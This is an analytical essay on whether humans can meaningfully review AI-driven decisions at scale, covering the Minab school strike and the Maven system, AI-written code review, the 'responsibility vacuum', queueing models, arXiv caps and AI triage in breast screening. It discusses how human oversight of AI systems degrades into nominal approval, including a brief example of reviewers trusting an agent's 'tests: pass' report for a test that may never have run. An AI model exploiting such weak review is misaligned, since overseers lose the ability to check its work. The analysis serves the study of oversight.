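The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence in one display. It ranks targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). US forces used it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

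A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer to check each target, because several teams can work at once and staff had begun preparing targets before the war. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a Zee News article relaying a Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials, reports that preparing target lists used to take hours and that Maven cut much of this work to minutes. Some of the time saved may have been on clerical work. The article does not say how long an officer spent on final approval or how many proposed targets officers rejected.

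On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but at some point between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base. The New York Times (2026) reviewed satellite images that showed public entrances and a sports field.

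One explanation is that the people approving the strike had the wrong information. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target before Central Command received the file, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blame the people who maintained the data. Reviewers who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt the target. If this is right, more time to review the same file might not have prevented the strike.

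Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date and approved strikes, according to CNN's sources, as relayed in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*. If that account is right, the commanders had a reason to check and decided not to wait. More reviewers would have helped only if the commanders had been willing to hold targets back until someone had checked them.

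The officials Bloomberg cites also blame overreliance on AI, saying that some Central Command staff expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials add that the order for a massive opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff, had reviewed the site.

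Several of these accounts could be true at once, but they do not establish that an AI system chose the school, or that a longer review would have saved it. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon's findings were still unpublished on 26 November, so the explanations come mainly from unnamed officials. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026, for CNN) reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual detailed intelligence review of the strike. One US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review.

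Distinguishing between the explanations would require the Pentagon to disclose which warnings the approving officers saw, how long they had each file, and how they handled other targets with equally old intelligence.

### Software and AI agents

Many software teams require a person to approve each change before it becomes part of the product, and AI has greatly increased the amount of code to approve. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited by Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

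Suppose an engineer spent one hour a day reviewing code in 2024, and the amount of code to review has since grown as fast as the amount contributed. Reviewing it all at the same depth would now take 45 hours a day. An engineer who spent a full eight-hour day on review would have less than a fifth as much time for each line as before. The calculation does not apply if the company lets some changes through without human review, or if automated tests now do part of the reviewer's job, and the published figures do not show whether either is the case.

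Google DeepMind also reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The 88% figure doesn't measure how many changes people reviewed, because a person might tell an agent what to build and then barely read the result, or might carefully read a change that needed no steering. Like Anthropic's figures, it also doesn't show how long reviewers took or how many changes they sent back.

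Reid and colleagues explain that the software that runs an agent can also include checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person approves its next action, such as running a command or changing a file. One task can produce many approval requests, and a request may show the command without explaining what it will do. To judge the command properly, a user may have to read other files first, which takes much longer than clicking "approve".

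### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove nominal review

Suppose reviewers approve 99.9% of what a system proposes. They may be approving everything by habit, or the system may be right 99.9% of the time. If p is the chance that a decision is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, and f the chance that the reviewer rejects a sound one by mistake, then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

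In the running example, the error rate p is 0.1%. A faultless reviewer approves 99.9% of cases, and one who approves everything approves 100%. A reviewer who misses every error but wrongly rejects one sound case in a hundred approves 99.0%, so looks the strictest of the three. When errors are rare, the approval rate depends much more on how many sound cases a reviewer rejects than on how many errors they catch.

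At first, even an unbroken run of approvals is little evidence of careless review. If one case in 1,000 contains an error, a faultless reviewer has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 cases. The chance falls below 5% only after about 3,000 cases, or 300 hours of work at ten an hour. With agents, a high approval rate is even less surprising, because the user has usually asked for the work and most of the agent's requests are steps towards it.

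How reviewers work is stronger evidence of nominal review than how often they agree with the software. They may approve cases faster than anyone could read them, never open the files they need, or approve cases with planted errors. The case against PxDx rests on reports that medical directors spent only seconds on each claim and didn't open the files. It would be much weaker if the only evidence were that they agreed with the software nearly every time.

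### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that nobody is responsible for a decision if the reviewers who signed it had no chance to understand it. They define a responsibility vacuum as a decision that takes effect although no one has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to approve, and capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what it does and how it might fail.

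G is the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval, and H is the rate at which reviewers can properly verify them. As long as G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand what they sign. In the running example, G is 5,000 an hour and H is 50 an hour for the whole team. H is the available reviewer time divided by the time each case needs, so G ≤ H is the same condition as Naito's V × L ≤ C.

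Romanchuk and Bondar add a threshold, τ. Once G exceeds τ × H, they argue, review does not just get worse but stops affecting decisions. Reviewers approve on the strength of substitutes for understanding, such as a green tick from an automated test. The paper lists five assumptions behind this result:

- The system's output can outgrow any fixed amount of human capacity.
- Each approval requires a formal human act.
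- Nobody is responsible for whole batches of decisions.
- The organisation values speed over depth of review.
- The organisation assigns authority decision by decision.

The argument is conceptual, with schematic examples and no measurements of reviewers or of τ. Romanchuk and Bondar say they need none, because they claim only that a threshold exists. Without measurements, the idea is hard to apply, since an organisation cannot tell from the paper whether it has crossed the threshold.

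A sharp threshold is also doubtful. The minimum time needed to read a case varies, so as the time per case falls, reviewers would become unable to understand the longest files first, and the overall decline could be gradual. In the patent data, grant rates did not jump suddenly when examiners' hours fell by about half, although the paper is about much larger overloads.

Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. The five in the example could examine 50 cases an hour properly and sign the other 4,950 unread. By the paper's definition, those 50 decisions would have someone with both authority and understanding. Or the team could refuse to sign anything it had not read and let the queue grow. A vacuum opens only if the organisation prefers signatures to delay, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth assumption. The vacuum is therefore partly a management choice, and managers can be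 held responsible for it.

How common the vacuum is depends on how much understanding its definition requires. Engineers relied on tests and colleagues' explanations long before AI wrote code, and few could foresee every way a change to a large program might fail. Under a very strict standard, much ordinary work would have a vacuum even when there were few decisions to review.

The idea fits the two earlier cases only in part. Cigna's medical directors had authority over individual claims, while the people who wrote the coverage policies presumably understood the rules that decided them. If the reports about Minab are right, an analyst knew the site had changed but had no say in the strike, while the officers with authority did not have the analyst's note. That would be close to a responsibility vacuum. But if commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, they knew enough to withhold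 approval, and it would be wrong to say nobody was responsible.

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that more automated tests make the vacuum worse. Software teams run such tests on every change, a practice called continuous integration. The tests can show that a program runs and passes the checks someone wrote for it, but not that those checks are sufficient or that the program does what people wanted. They argue that as the number of passing tests grows, hurried reviewers look at the test results instead of reading the code. Over time, reading the code is no longer a normal part of review, and H itself falls. In one of their examples, a program only looks for the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report, so the reviewer may be relying on a test that never ran.

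Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when automated tests run first. There is some indirect evidence for this, such as a small study in which radiologists overlooked more of the cancers that an AI had failed to mark. But tests also remove errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, 0.3% of all decisions are errors that slip through. If tests cut the error rate to 0.1% and reviewers then catch only 20% of the remaining errors, that share falls to 0.08%. In this example, tests that remove more than 70% of errors would reduce the number that slip through even if reviewers stopped reading altogether, because less than 30% of the original errors would remain.

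This calculation treats all errors alike, but tests catch some kinds better than others. For a flaw that no test covers, such as a feature that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, p stays the same while d falls, so more of these flaws get through. More testing could therefore reduce errors overall while letting through more of those that only a person would notice. To measure this effect, researchers could plant flaws that the tests cannot detect and have reviewers check the same code changes with and without the test results.

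The tests may also save the time reviewers spend running the program by hand. Reviewers could use that time to read the code, which would raise H, but Romanchuk and Bondar expect organisations to use the time to approve more changes instead. This prediction about managers is plausible where they reward speed, but it does not follow from the arithmetic.

Romanchuk and Bondar see three possible responses. An organisation can slow the system down until reviewers can keep up, make someone responsible for whole batches or for the system as a whole, or let the system act by itself and accept liability for the results. Only slowing down lets people give informed approval to every decision. The paper omits hiring more reviewers because it assumes that a system's output can outgrow any fixed staff.

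## Can hiring reviewers or limiting the volume close the gap?

When an AI system decides more cases than reviewers can examine, an organisation can hire more reviewers or send fewer cases to review. Either measure works if it keeps the load below capacity. But waits become long well before a team reaches full capacity, and the load may later grow faster than the staff.

### Waiting times near full capacity

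Utilisation is the number of cases that arrive in a given time divided by the number the reviewers can handle in that time. A reviewer who can examine ten cases an hour and receives nine has a utilisation of 90%, which leaves six free minutes in the hour. Waits can still be long because cases arrive unevenly. When none arrives, the reviewer cannot save the free minutes for later, and when several arrive together, all but one must wait. A busier reviewer has less free time to clear one bunch before the next arrives.

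In the simplest standard model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and some take much longer than others. The average wait before a review begins is

wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is utilisation. As u approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. The table gives the results for six-minute reviews, along with those for five reviewers who share one queue.

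| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | under 1 minute |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 594 minutes | 117 minutes |

Sharing a queue helps because a case has to wait only when all five reviewers are busy. Predictable review times also help. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits for one reviewer would be half as long. With either change, waits still rise steeply near full capacity, so a manager who fills reviewers' idle minutes with more cases to avoid waste will lengthen the waits.

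When utilisation is above 100%, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose the system in the running example decides 90% of its cases alone and refers the other 10% to people. Reviewers then receive 500 cases an hour but can handle only 50. After an eight-hour day, 3,600 cases are waiting, and a new case joining the queue will wait 72 working hours. To keep utilisation at 90%, the organisation would need 56 reviewers or would have to refer only 45 cases an hour, which is 0.9% of the total.

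Long backlogs also occur where people do the work without a machine. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports that nearly one million scan results in England took more than a month, despite record spending on outside readers in 2025.

### Compound growth and steady hiring

Naito asks how long a team that can keep up today will go on doing so. The load, W, is the V × L of the capacity condition. If the number of cases grows by 20% a year and the time per case by 8%, the load grows by about 30%. With a yearly growth rate g, the load after t years is

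W(t) = W₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ

Hiring and training add the same amount of capacity each year, a fixed fraction a of the original:

C(t) = C₀ × (1 + a × t)

Let s be the initial capacity divided by the initial load, so that a team with s = 2 starts with twice the capacity it needs. The load catches up with capacity when

(1 + g)ᵗ = s × (1 + a × t)

This must happen eventually, however large s is, because compound growth adds more each year than the year before and steady hiring doesn't.

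If a team starts with twice the capacity it needs, hires nobody, and sees its load grow 30% a year, the load catches up after 2.6 years. If the team adds 15% of its original capacity every year, it lasts 4.7 years. If it doubles its staff at the start and then stops hiring, it lasts 5.3 years. Each further doubling adds 2.6 years and takes twice as many new reviewers as the last. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would add only 11.4 years.

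Naito concludes that slowing the growth of the load is a more lasting remedy than adding capacity, but the advantage depends on how early the organisation acts. For the team that starts with twice the capacity it needs, halving growth to 15% extends the time before the load exceeds capacity from 2.6 to 5.0 years, slightly less than doubling the staff would. For a team that starts with ten times the capacity it needs, halving growth extends that time from 8.8 to 16.5 years, while doubling the staff extends it to 11.4.

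The mathematics is sound, but nobody has calibrated the model against a real institution. There is some evidence that volume is growing quickly. Researchers who adopted language models increased their output of papers by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. Those were one-time increases, so Naito has to assume a speed of adoption to turn them into overall growth of 10% to 27% a year. Growth can also come in bursts. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and no office can train examiners that quickly.

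The evidence that each review takes longer is much weaker. Data & Society, a research institute, reports that volunteers who screen papers used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. They now receive fluent but meaningless papers that they can often detect only by reading more carefully. This suggests that reviews take longer, but nobody has measured the change.

The assumption about hiring is easier to dispute. Naito shows that if the workforce also grows by a fixed percentage each year, the load overtakes it only if the load grows by a higher percentage. AI might also make reviewers faster every year, but Naito counts such help as a single limited gain and argues that where a person is accountable, someone must still check the AI's checking. No load grows by 30% a year forever, and if growth levels off, an employer can eventually catch up.

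In the running example, the load is already 100 times what the reviewers can handle. If the load grew 30% a year, an organisation that hired all 500 reviewers it needs now would need another 150 after one year and about 1,860 in total after five.

### How quickly can a profession grow?

Radiologists are a good test of how fast an employer can add skilled reviewers, because hospitals count both their radiologists and their scans. Radiologists mostly read scans themselves rather than check a machine's decisions, but hospitals would have to train them the same way to do that checking.

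In 2025 the UK had 32% fewer senior radiologists than it needed, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The college expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030. It campaigns for more radiologists, and its shortfall figures depend on its own view of what safe care requires. The growth rates of scans and staff depend less on that view. From 2020 to 2025, complex scans such as CT and MRI increased by an average of 5.9% a year, while the number of senior radiologists increased by 3.9% a year.

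At those rates, each radiologist had about 10% more complex scans to read after five years. Because the workforce also grew at a compound rate, the gap widened by only about 1.9% a year, far more slowly than in the 30% example. In its economic modelling, the college assumes productivity gains of 1.9% a year, in line with official targets for England. That would roughly stop the gap from widening but would not remove the existing shortage. The gap widened faster in the most recent year, when complex imaging in England rose by 9% and the UK workforce grew by 4.3%.

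Specialist training takes 5.8 years on average, so a hospital that funds a new place today gets a qualified radiologist in the early 2030s. Each training place had 11 applicants in 2025, but places and money are short, and 38% of departments had a hiring freeze that year. The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that 10% more training places would close half of the shortfall, but only after ten years. Trainees also need supervision from radiologists who are already too busy.

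In 2025, hospitals spent £362 million on extra reading time from outside companies, overtime and temporary staff, enough to pay 3,033 full-time radiologists. Some of that money pays for more hours from the same people, since about three in ten of the health service's senior radiologists also work for the outside companies. 90% of the doctors who run radiology departments worry that outsourcing creates extra work, such as double-checking reports.

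So far, AI has done little to speed up the work. Of the UK departments that use AI to help interpret images, 13% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly three-quarters had seen no change. One radiologist described checking the AI's results on stroke scans, often concluding that they were wrong, and then having to explain the disagreement in the report. AI that helps take the images increased workloads more often than it reduced them, perhaps because faster scanners produce more scans to read.

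These are department heads' opinions, not measured reading times, and the college began collecting them in September 2025, so they don't cover newer tools. American accounts are similar. Andrew Moriarity, who leads a radiology practice in Michigan and is optimistic about AI, told Issue Number One, a student news site, that current tools add work because radiologists must verify the output. Screening programmes can save more labour by letting AI replace one of two readers, but that reduces the number of human readings rather than speeding up each one.

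Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is expected to grow by 26% or more over the next three decades, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that computers would replace them within five years. Growth of 26% over that period is less than 1% a year, so if demand for scans keeps growing at close to its recent pace, most of the extra capacity will have to come from something other than additional radiologists.

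### Caps on what people may submit

The opposite remedy is to reduce the number of cases that enter review. arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, has tried this. Volunteer moderators check each paper before it appears. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, about 10% a year, and then to 40,363 in September 2026, about 40% a year. AI tools had removed the practical limit on how many papers one person could write.

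Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two new papers a month. The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

In the cap's first month, submissions rose to a record 42,152, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have risen more without it.

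The total may also be the wrong measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with poor papers. He said good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026). If the cap stops the worst of these authors, moderators could have less work even while the total rises. Checking this would require arXiv to publish how long moderators spend on papers and how long authors wait.

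A cap on each person is also easy to get around. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. Naito argues that a binding limit on submissions stops the growth in volume, but a limit per person does so only if the number of people submitting stays the same.

People may also put more into each submission. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where an office charges for claims but effectively not for length, applications have grown longer for two decades. With AI, lengthening a document takes almost no effort. The workload can therefore exceed capacity even if the number of cases stays flat, because each case takes longer to review.

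### Flow-by-Flow

Naito proposes a scheme called Flow-by-Flow. It limits the load without judging the quality of submissions, since an AI judge could be wrong and a human judge would use up the time the scheme is supposed to save.

The institution first estimates how much work each submission will take to review by counting features such as claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the median for past submissions in the same field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the median number of claims, three times the median length and fewer references than the median scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, so the short reference list doesn't offset the extra length. Nobody has yet tested whether such a score predicts review time.

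The institution then caps the total time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. This protects the reviewers even if the scores are wrong, because they finish fewer submissions when some take longer than expected. Applicants can still face delays, because the backlog grows without limit if the submissions admitted each week need more than 100 hours of review.

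Submissions that score too high, or that exceed a person's allowance, carry an extra burden. In Naito's illustration, the applicant must wait in person at an office that checks identity. With a base time of two hours, a submission at eight times the threshold requires 16 hours of waiting. Naito prefers requiring time to charging a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people. The burden is meant to make mass submission difficult again, because 100,000 oversized drafts would require 100,000 separate waits.

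This would deter people who send many low-value submissions, but not anyone with a valuable case. If a submission is worth 10,000 and someone can be hired to wait for 30 an hour, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to discourage a submission at twice the threshold. Naito presents the waiting room only as proof that such a scheme is possible and does not recommend it.

Naito ran a simulation to estimate how much longer Flow-by-Flow would keep the load within capacity. Each of the 100,000 runs started with an institution using 10 to 50% of its capacity, and drew growth rates and other unknowns at random from assumed ranges. The load exceeded capacity after a median of five years with hiring alone, and eight years when a cap on submissions and the score were added. The median gain was three years, and the middle half of the gains ranged from one to four years.

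The gain depends heavily on how long the score works. If applicants learn to evade it within about six years, the scheme beats hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs, and Naito thinks they might learn within one or two. The cap on submissions is more dependable. If the number of cases grows but the time each one takes does not, the cap alone keeps the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years. Nobody has tried the scheme, so the three-year figure follows from assumed ranges and is not a forecast.

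Even in the simulation, the scheme leaves half of all demand above capacity by the tenth year of the median run, compared with 82% under hiring alone. By the twentieth year, the share is above 90% whatever the institution does. The institution then has to choose who waits, by quota, lottery or a longer queue. A patent applicant can keep the legal filing date while waiting, but some decisions lose their value if they come late, and the law often guarantees a decision within a reasonable time.

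The burden would also be unequal. Waiting is hardest for people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries, while a large company can hire others to wait. Naito replies that an overloaded institution already rations its attention through delays and careless review, which hurts the same people, only less visibly. This is a reasonable defence of limits at a journal but a weaker one at a court, where access is a right. Naito accepts that a cap on each person would be much harder to justify there.

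### Where reviewers can keep up

The gap will not necessarily grow. Naito excludes hospitals with a fixed medical staff from the argument and accepts that more staff or better tools may be enough to keep pace there.

British radiology supports this only in part. Its workload grows by single digits, and hiring could keep up with that, but hospitals have not hired enough people. The caseload also depends on how many scans doctors order for the patients they see. Emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while emergency visits per head stayed about the same. The Royal College of Radiologists believes that doctors order too many scans that do not help the patient, and wants every hospital to have software that guides doctors to the right test. Hospitals can therefore reduce the load as well as add staff, without turning away anyone who needs a scan.

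An organisation that runs its own automated system has even more control, because it can slow the system down. In the running example, the system would have to cut its output from 5,000 cases an hour to about 45 for five people to review every case with tolerable waits. How much harm that does depends on where the cases come from. If they exist only because deciding them came to take so little effort, like the thousands of extra refusals Cigna expected from adding one nerve test to its system, the organisation can drop them with little harm to anyone else. If they are applications for benefits or loans, slowing the system down makes people wait longer for an answer.

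## Can cancer screening safely leave some scans unread?

Hospitals could also reduce radiologists' workload by not showing them scans that an AI system rates as very unlikely to contain cancer. Breast screening is a good test of this idea because programmes find out within a few years about many of the cancers they missed. There is now strong evidence that one reader with AI can replace two for most mammograms, but the evidence for using no reader at all is newer and weaker.

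### How a breast screening programme works

Breast screening programmes invite healthy women every three years in England and every 18 months to two years in Sweden. A standard examination is two X-ray images of each breast. In most European programmes, two readers examine the images, which is called double reading. If either suspects cancer, a third reader or a meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

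*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that Norway's breast screening programme screened about 247,000 women in 2024, recalled 3.2% of them and found cancer in 0.63%. With two readers per woman, that is one cancer for every 317 readings. Half of the readings took 25 seconds or less, but the average was 41 seconds, which comes to about three and a half hours of reading for each cancer found.

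The second reader finds relatively few of these cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Programmes that use double reading therefore already accept about 2,300 extra readings for each additional cancer, a useful benchmark for judging whether low-risk scans are worth reading.

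### Interval cancers as a measure of safety

A screening programme cannot tell on the day of a scan how many cancers it has missed. It has to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable measure, because some of them would never have caused harm. Doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. If a new method finds dangerous cancers earlier, interval cancers should eventually become less common.

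Readers' mistakes explain only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw a possible miss in 31.1% of cases and no sign of cancer in the rest. Better reading by people could therefore prevent at most about a third of interval cancers, although AI might pick up signs that people cannot see. Interval cancers are also rare, at fewer than two per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial described next, so a trial needs about 100,000 women and years of follow-up to compare two methods.

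### One reader for most scans

The Swedish trial, MASAI, was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. It assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score, and for the riskier scans they could also display marks on suspicious areas.

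The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the standard group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the standard group (5.0 per 1,000). They recalled 2.1% of women in the AI group and 1.9% in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial's main purpose was to compare interval cancers, and those results came out in January 2026. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening noninferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

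AI-supported screening passed narrowly, since the data are compatible with an increase in interval cancers of up to 18%. They are also compatible with no difference, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59). The researchers present these encouraging differences only as descriptions.

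Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. The lowest grade of the most common in situ cancer did not increase, which makes overdiagnosis less of a worry.

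At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not test leaving scans unread. Gommers said in a statement carried by the health-care news site AJMC that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

The trial does show how few cancers radiologists find among the scans with the lowest scores. In an interim analysis, Lång and colleagues counted six cancers among 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in 14 among scans that scored 10. At their assumed speed of 50 scans an hour, a radiologist would read low-risk scans for about 100 hours to find one cancer. Leaving all of these scans unread would have cut readings by about 81% instead of 44%, but the programme would have missed six of the 244 cancers it found. The radiologists may have missed other cancers in this group, because they knew the scores were low and may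 have looked less carefully.

A larger British trial, called EDITH, has just begun. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), an entry in a public register of trials, it will assign whole clinic days at random to one of three arrangements:

- Two people read each scan, as now.
- One person reads each scan and AI acts as the second reader.
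- AI sorts scans first, and one or two people read each scan depending on its score.

The trial's target is 660,000 women, which public announcements round up to nearly 700,000. In November 2026 NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that recruitment had started in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. It is due to continue until November 2028. The researchers want to know whether either AI arrangement finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women without recalling more than two extra women per 1,000. They will count interval cancers later.

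Some evidence already supports using AI as a second reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. EDITH will test this with random assignment and several AI systems. At least one person will read every scan, so it won't settle whether scans can go unread either.

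### No reader for low-risk scans

A Spanish trial, AITIC, came closer to testing unread scans. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compared two strategies on the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI strategy, the AI system Transpara scored every scan, and those that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

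The AI strategy left 19,917 scans unread and reduced the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, 15.2% more than the 198 found with the standard strategy. It also recalled 14.8% more women (5.5% instead of 4.8%). The researchers had allowed for an increase in recalls of at most 5%, and the whole confidence interval, 9.0% to 20.6%, was above that limit, so the AI strategy failed that test.

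Both strategies ran in parallel, so no woman's result depended on AI alone. Radiologists in the standard strategy read the 19,917 scans that the AI strategy left unread and found 11 cancers, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. At that rate, about one cancer per 1,800 scans, two radiologists would do about 3,600 readings to find each cancer, compared with the 2,300 that programmes already accept for each cancer found only through double reading.

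Overall, the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the standard strategy found, and found 54 that the standard strategy missed. Those 54 were in scans that radiologists read with AI support, so a programme could get most of the benefit while still having radiologists read every scan. Leaving scans unread saves time but misses up to 11 cancers.

Nine of those 11 cancers were in women screened by tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered picture of the breast. The workload figures for each method imply that about 9,150 of the unread scans were tomosynthesis and 10,760 were ordinary mammograms. The standard readers found about one cancer in 1,000 unread tomosynthesis scans, but only one in 5,400 unread mammograms. The second figure rests on two cancers, but it is close to the one in 5,000 from MASAI, which used ordinary mammograms and the same version of Transpara.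 The AI may be worse at scoring tomosynthesis. Or tomosynthesis may show radiologists subtle cancers that they would miss on an ordinary mammogram, in which case the mammogram figure understates how many cancers were there.

These counts exclude cancers that both strategies missed. The trial also cannot compare interval cancers between the strategies, because doctors treat any cancer that either one finds, so it cannot appear later as a miss by the other. To learn what happens when nobody reads low-risk scans, researchers would have to randomly assign women to a programme that actually leaves those scans unread and follow the women for at least two years.

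The largest study, PRAIM, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites to see how German radiologists used AI in everyday screening (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each scan and could choose whether to use a viewer with an AI system called Vara. The viewer labelled more than half of scans "normal". It also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists when they were about to clear a scan the AI rated highly suspicious, and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

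Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the normal label, 30 on scans without a label or warning, and 99 on scans that could trigger the safety net. After adjustment, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were about the same.

More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment. Without it, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a gain of about 8% instead of 17.6%. The adjustment was needed because some radiologists read the scans labelled normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the women with cancer in the group without AI. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their planned analysis. They compared scans that had the same AI label and the same pair of readers, and gave most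 weight to readers who often used both viewers. The adjustment held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the system.

At least two radiologists read each scan in PRAIM, the German study, so its data can be used to estimate how many cancers would be missed if some scans went unread. Across both groups, the radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 scans that the AI had labelled normal, or about one in 5,800. Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if nobody had read those scans. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls were 15.0% lower, and the number of readings fell by 56.7%. The recalculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as they did in the study.

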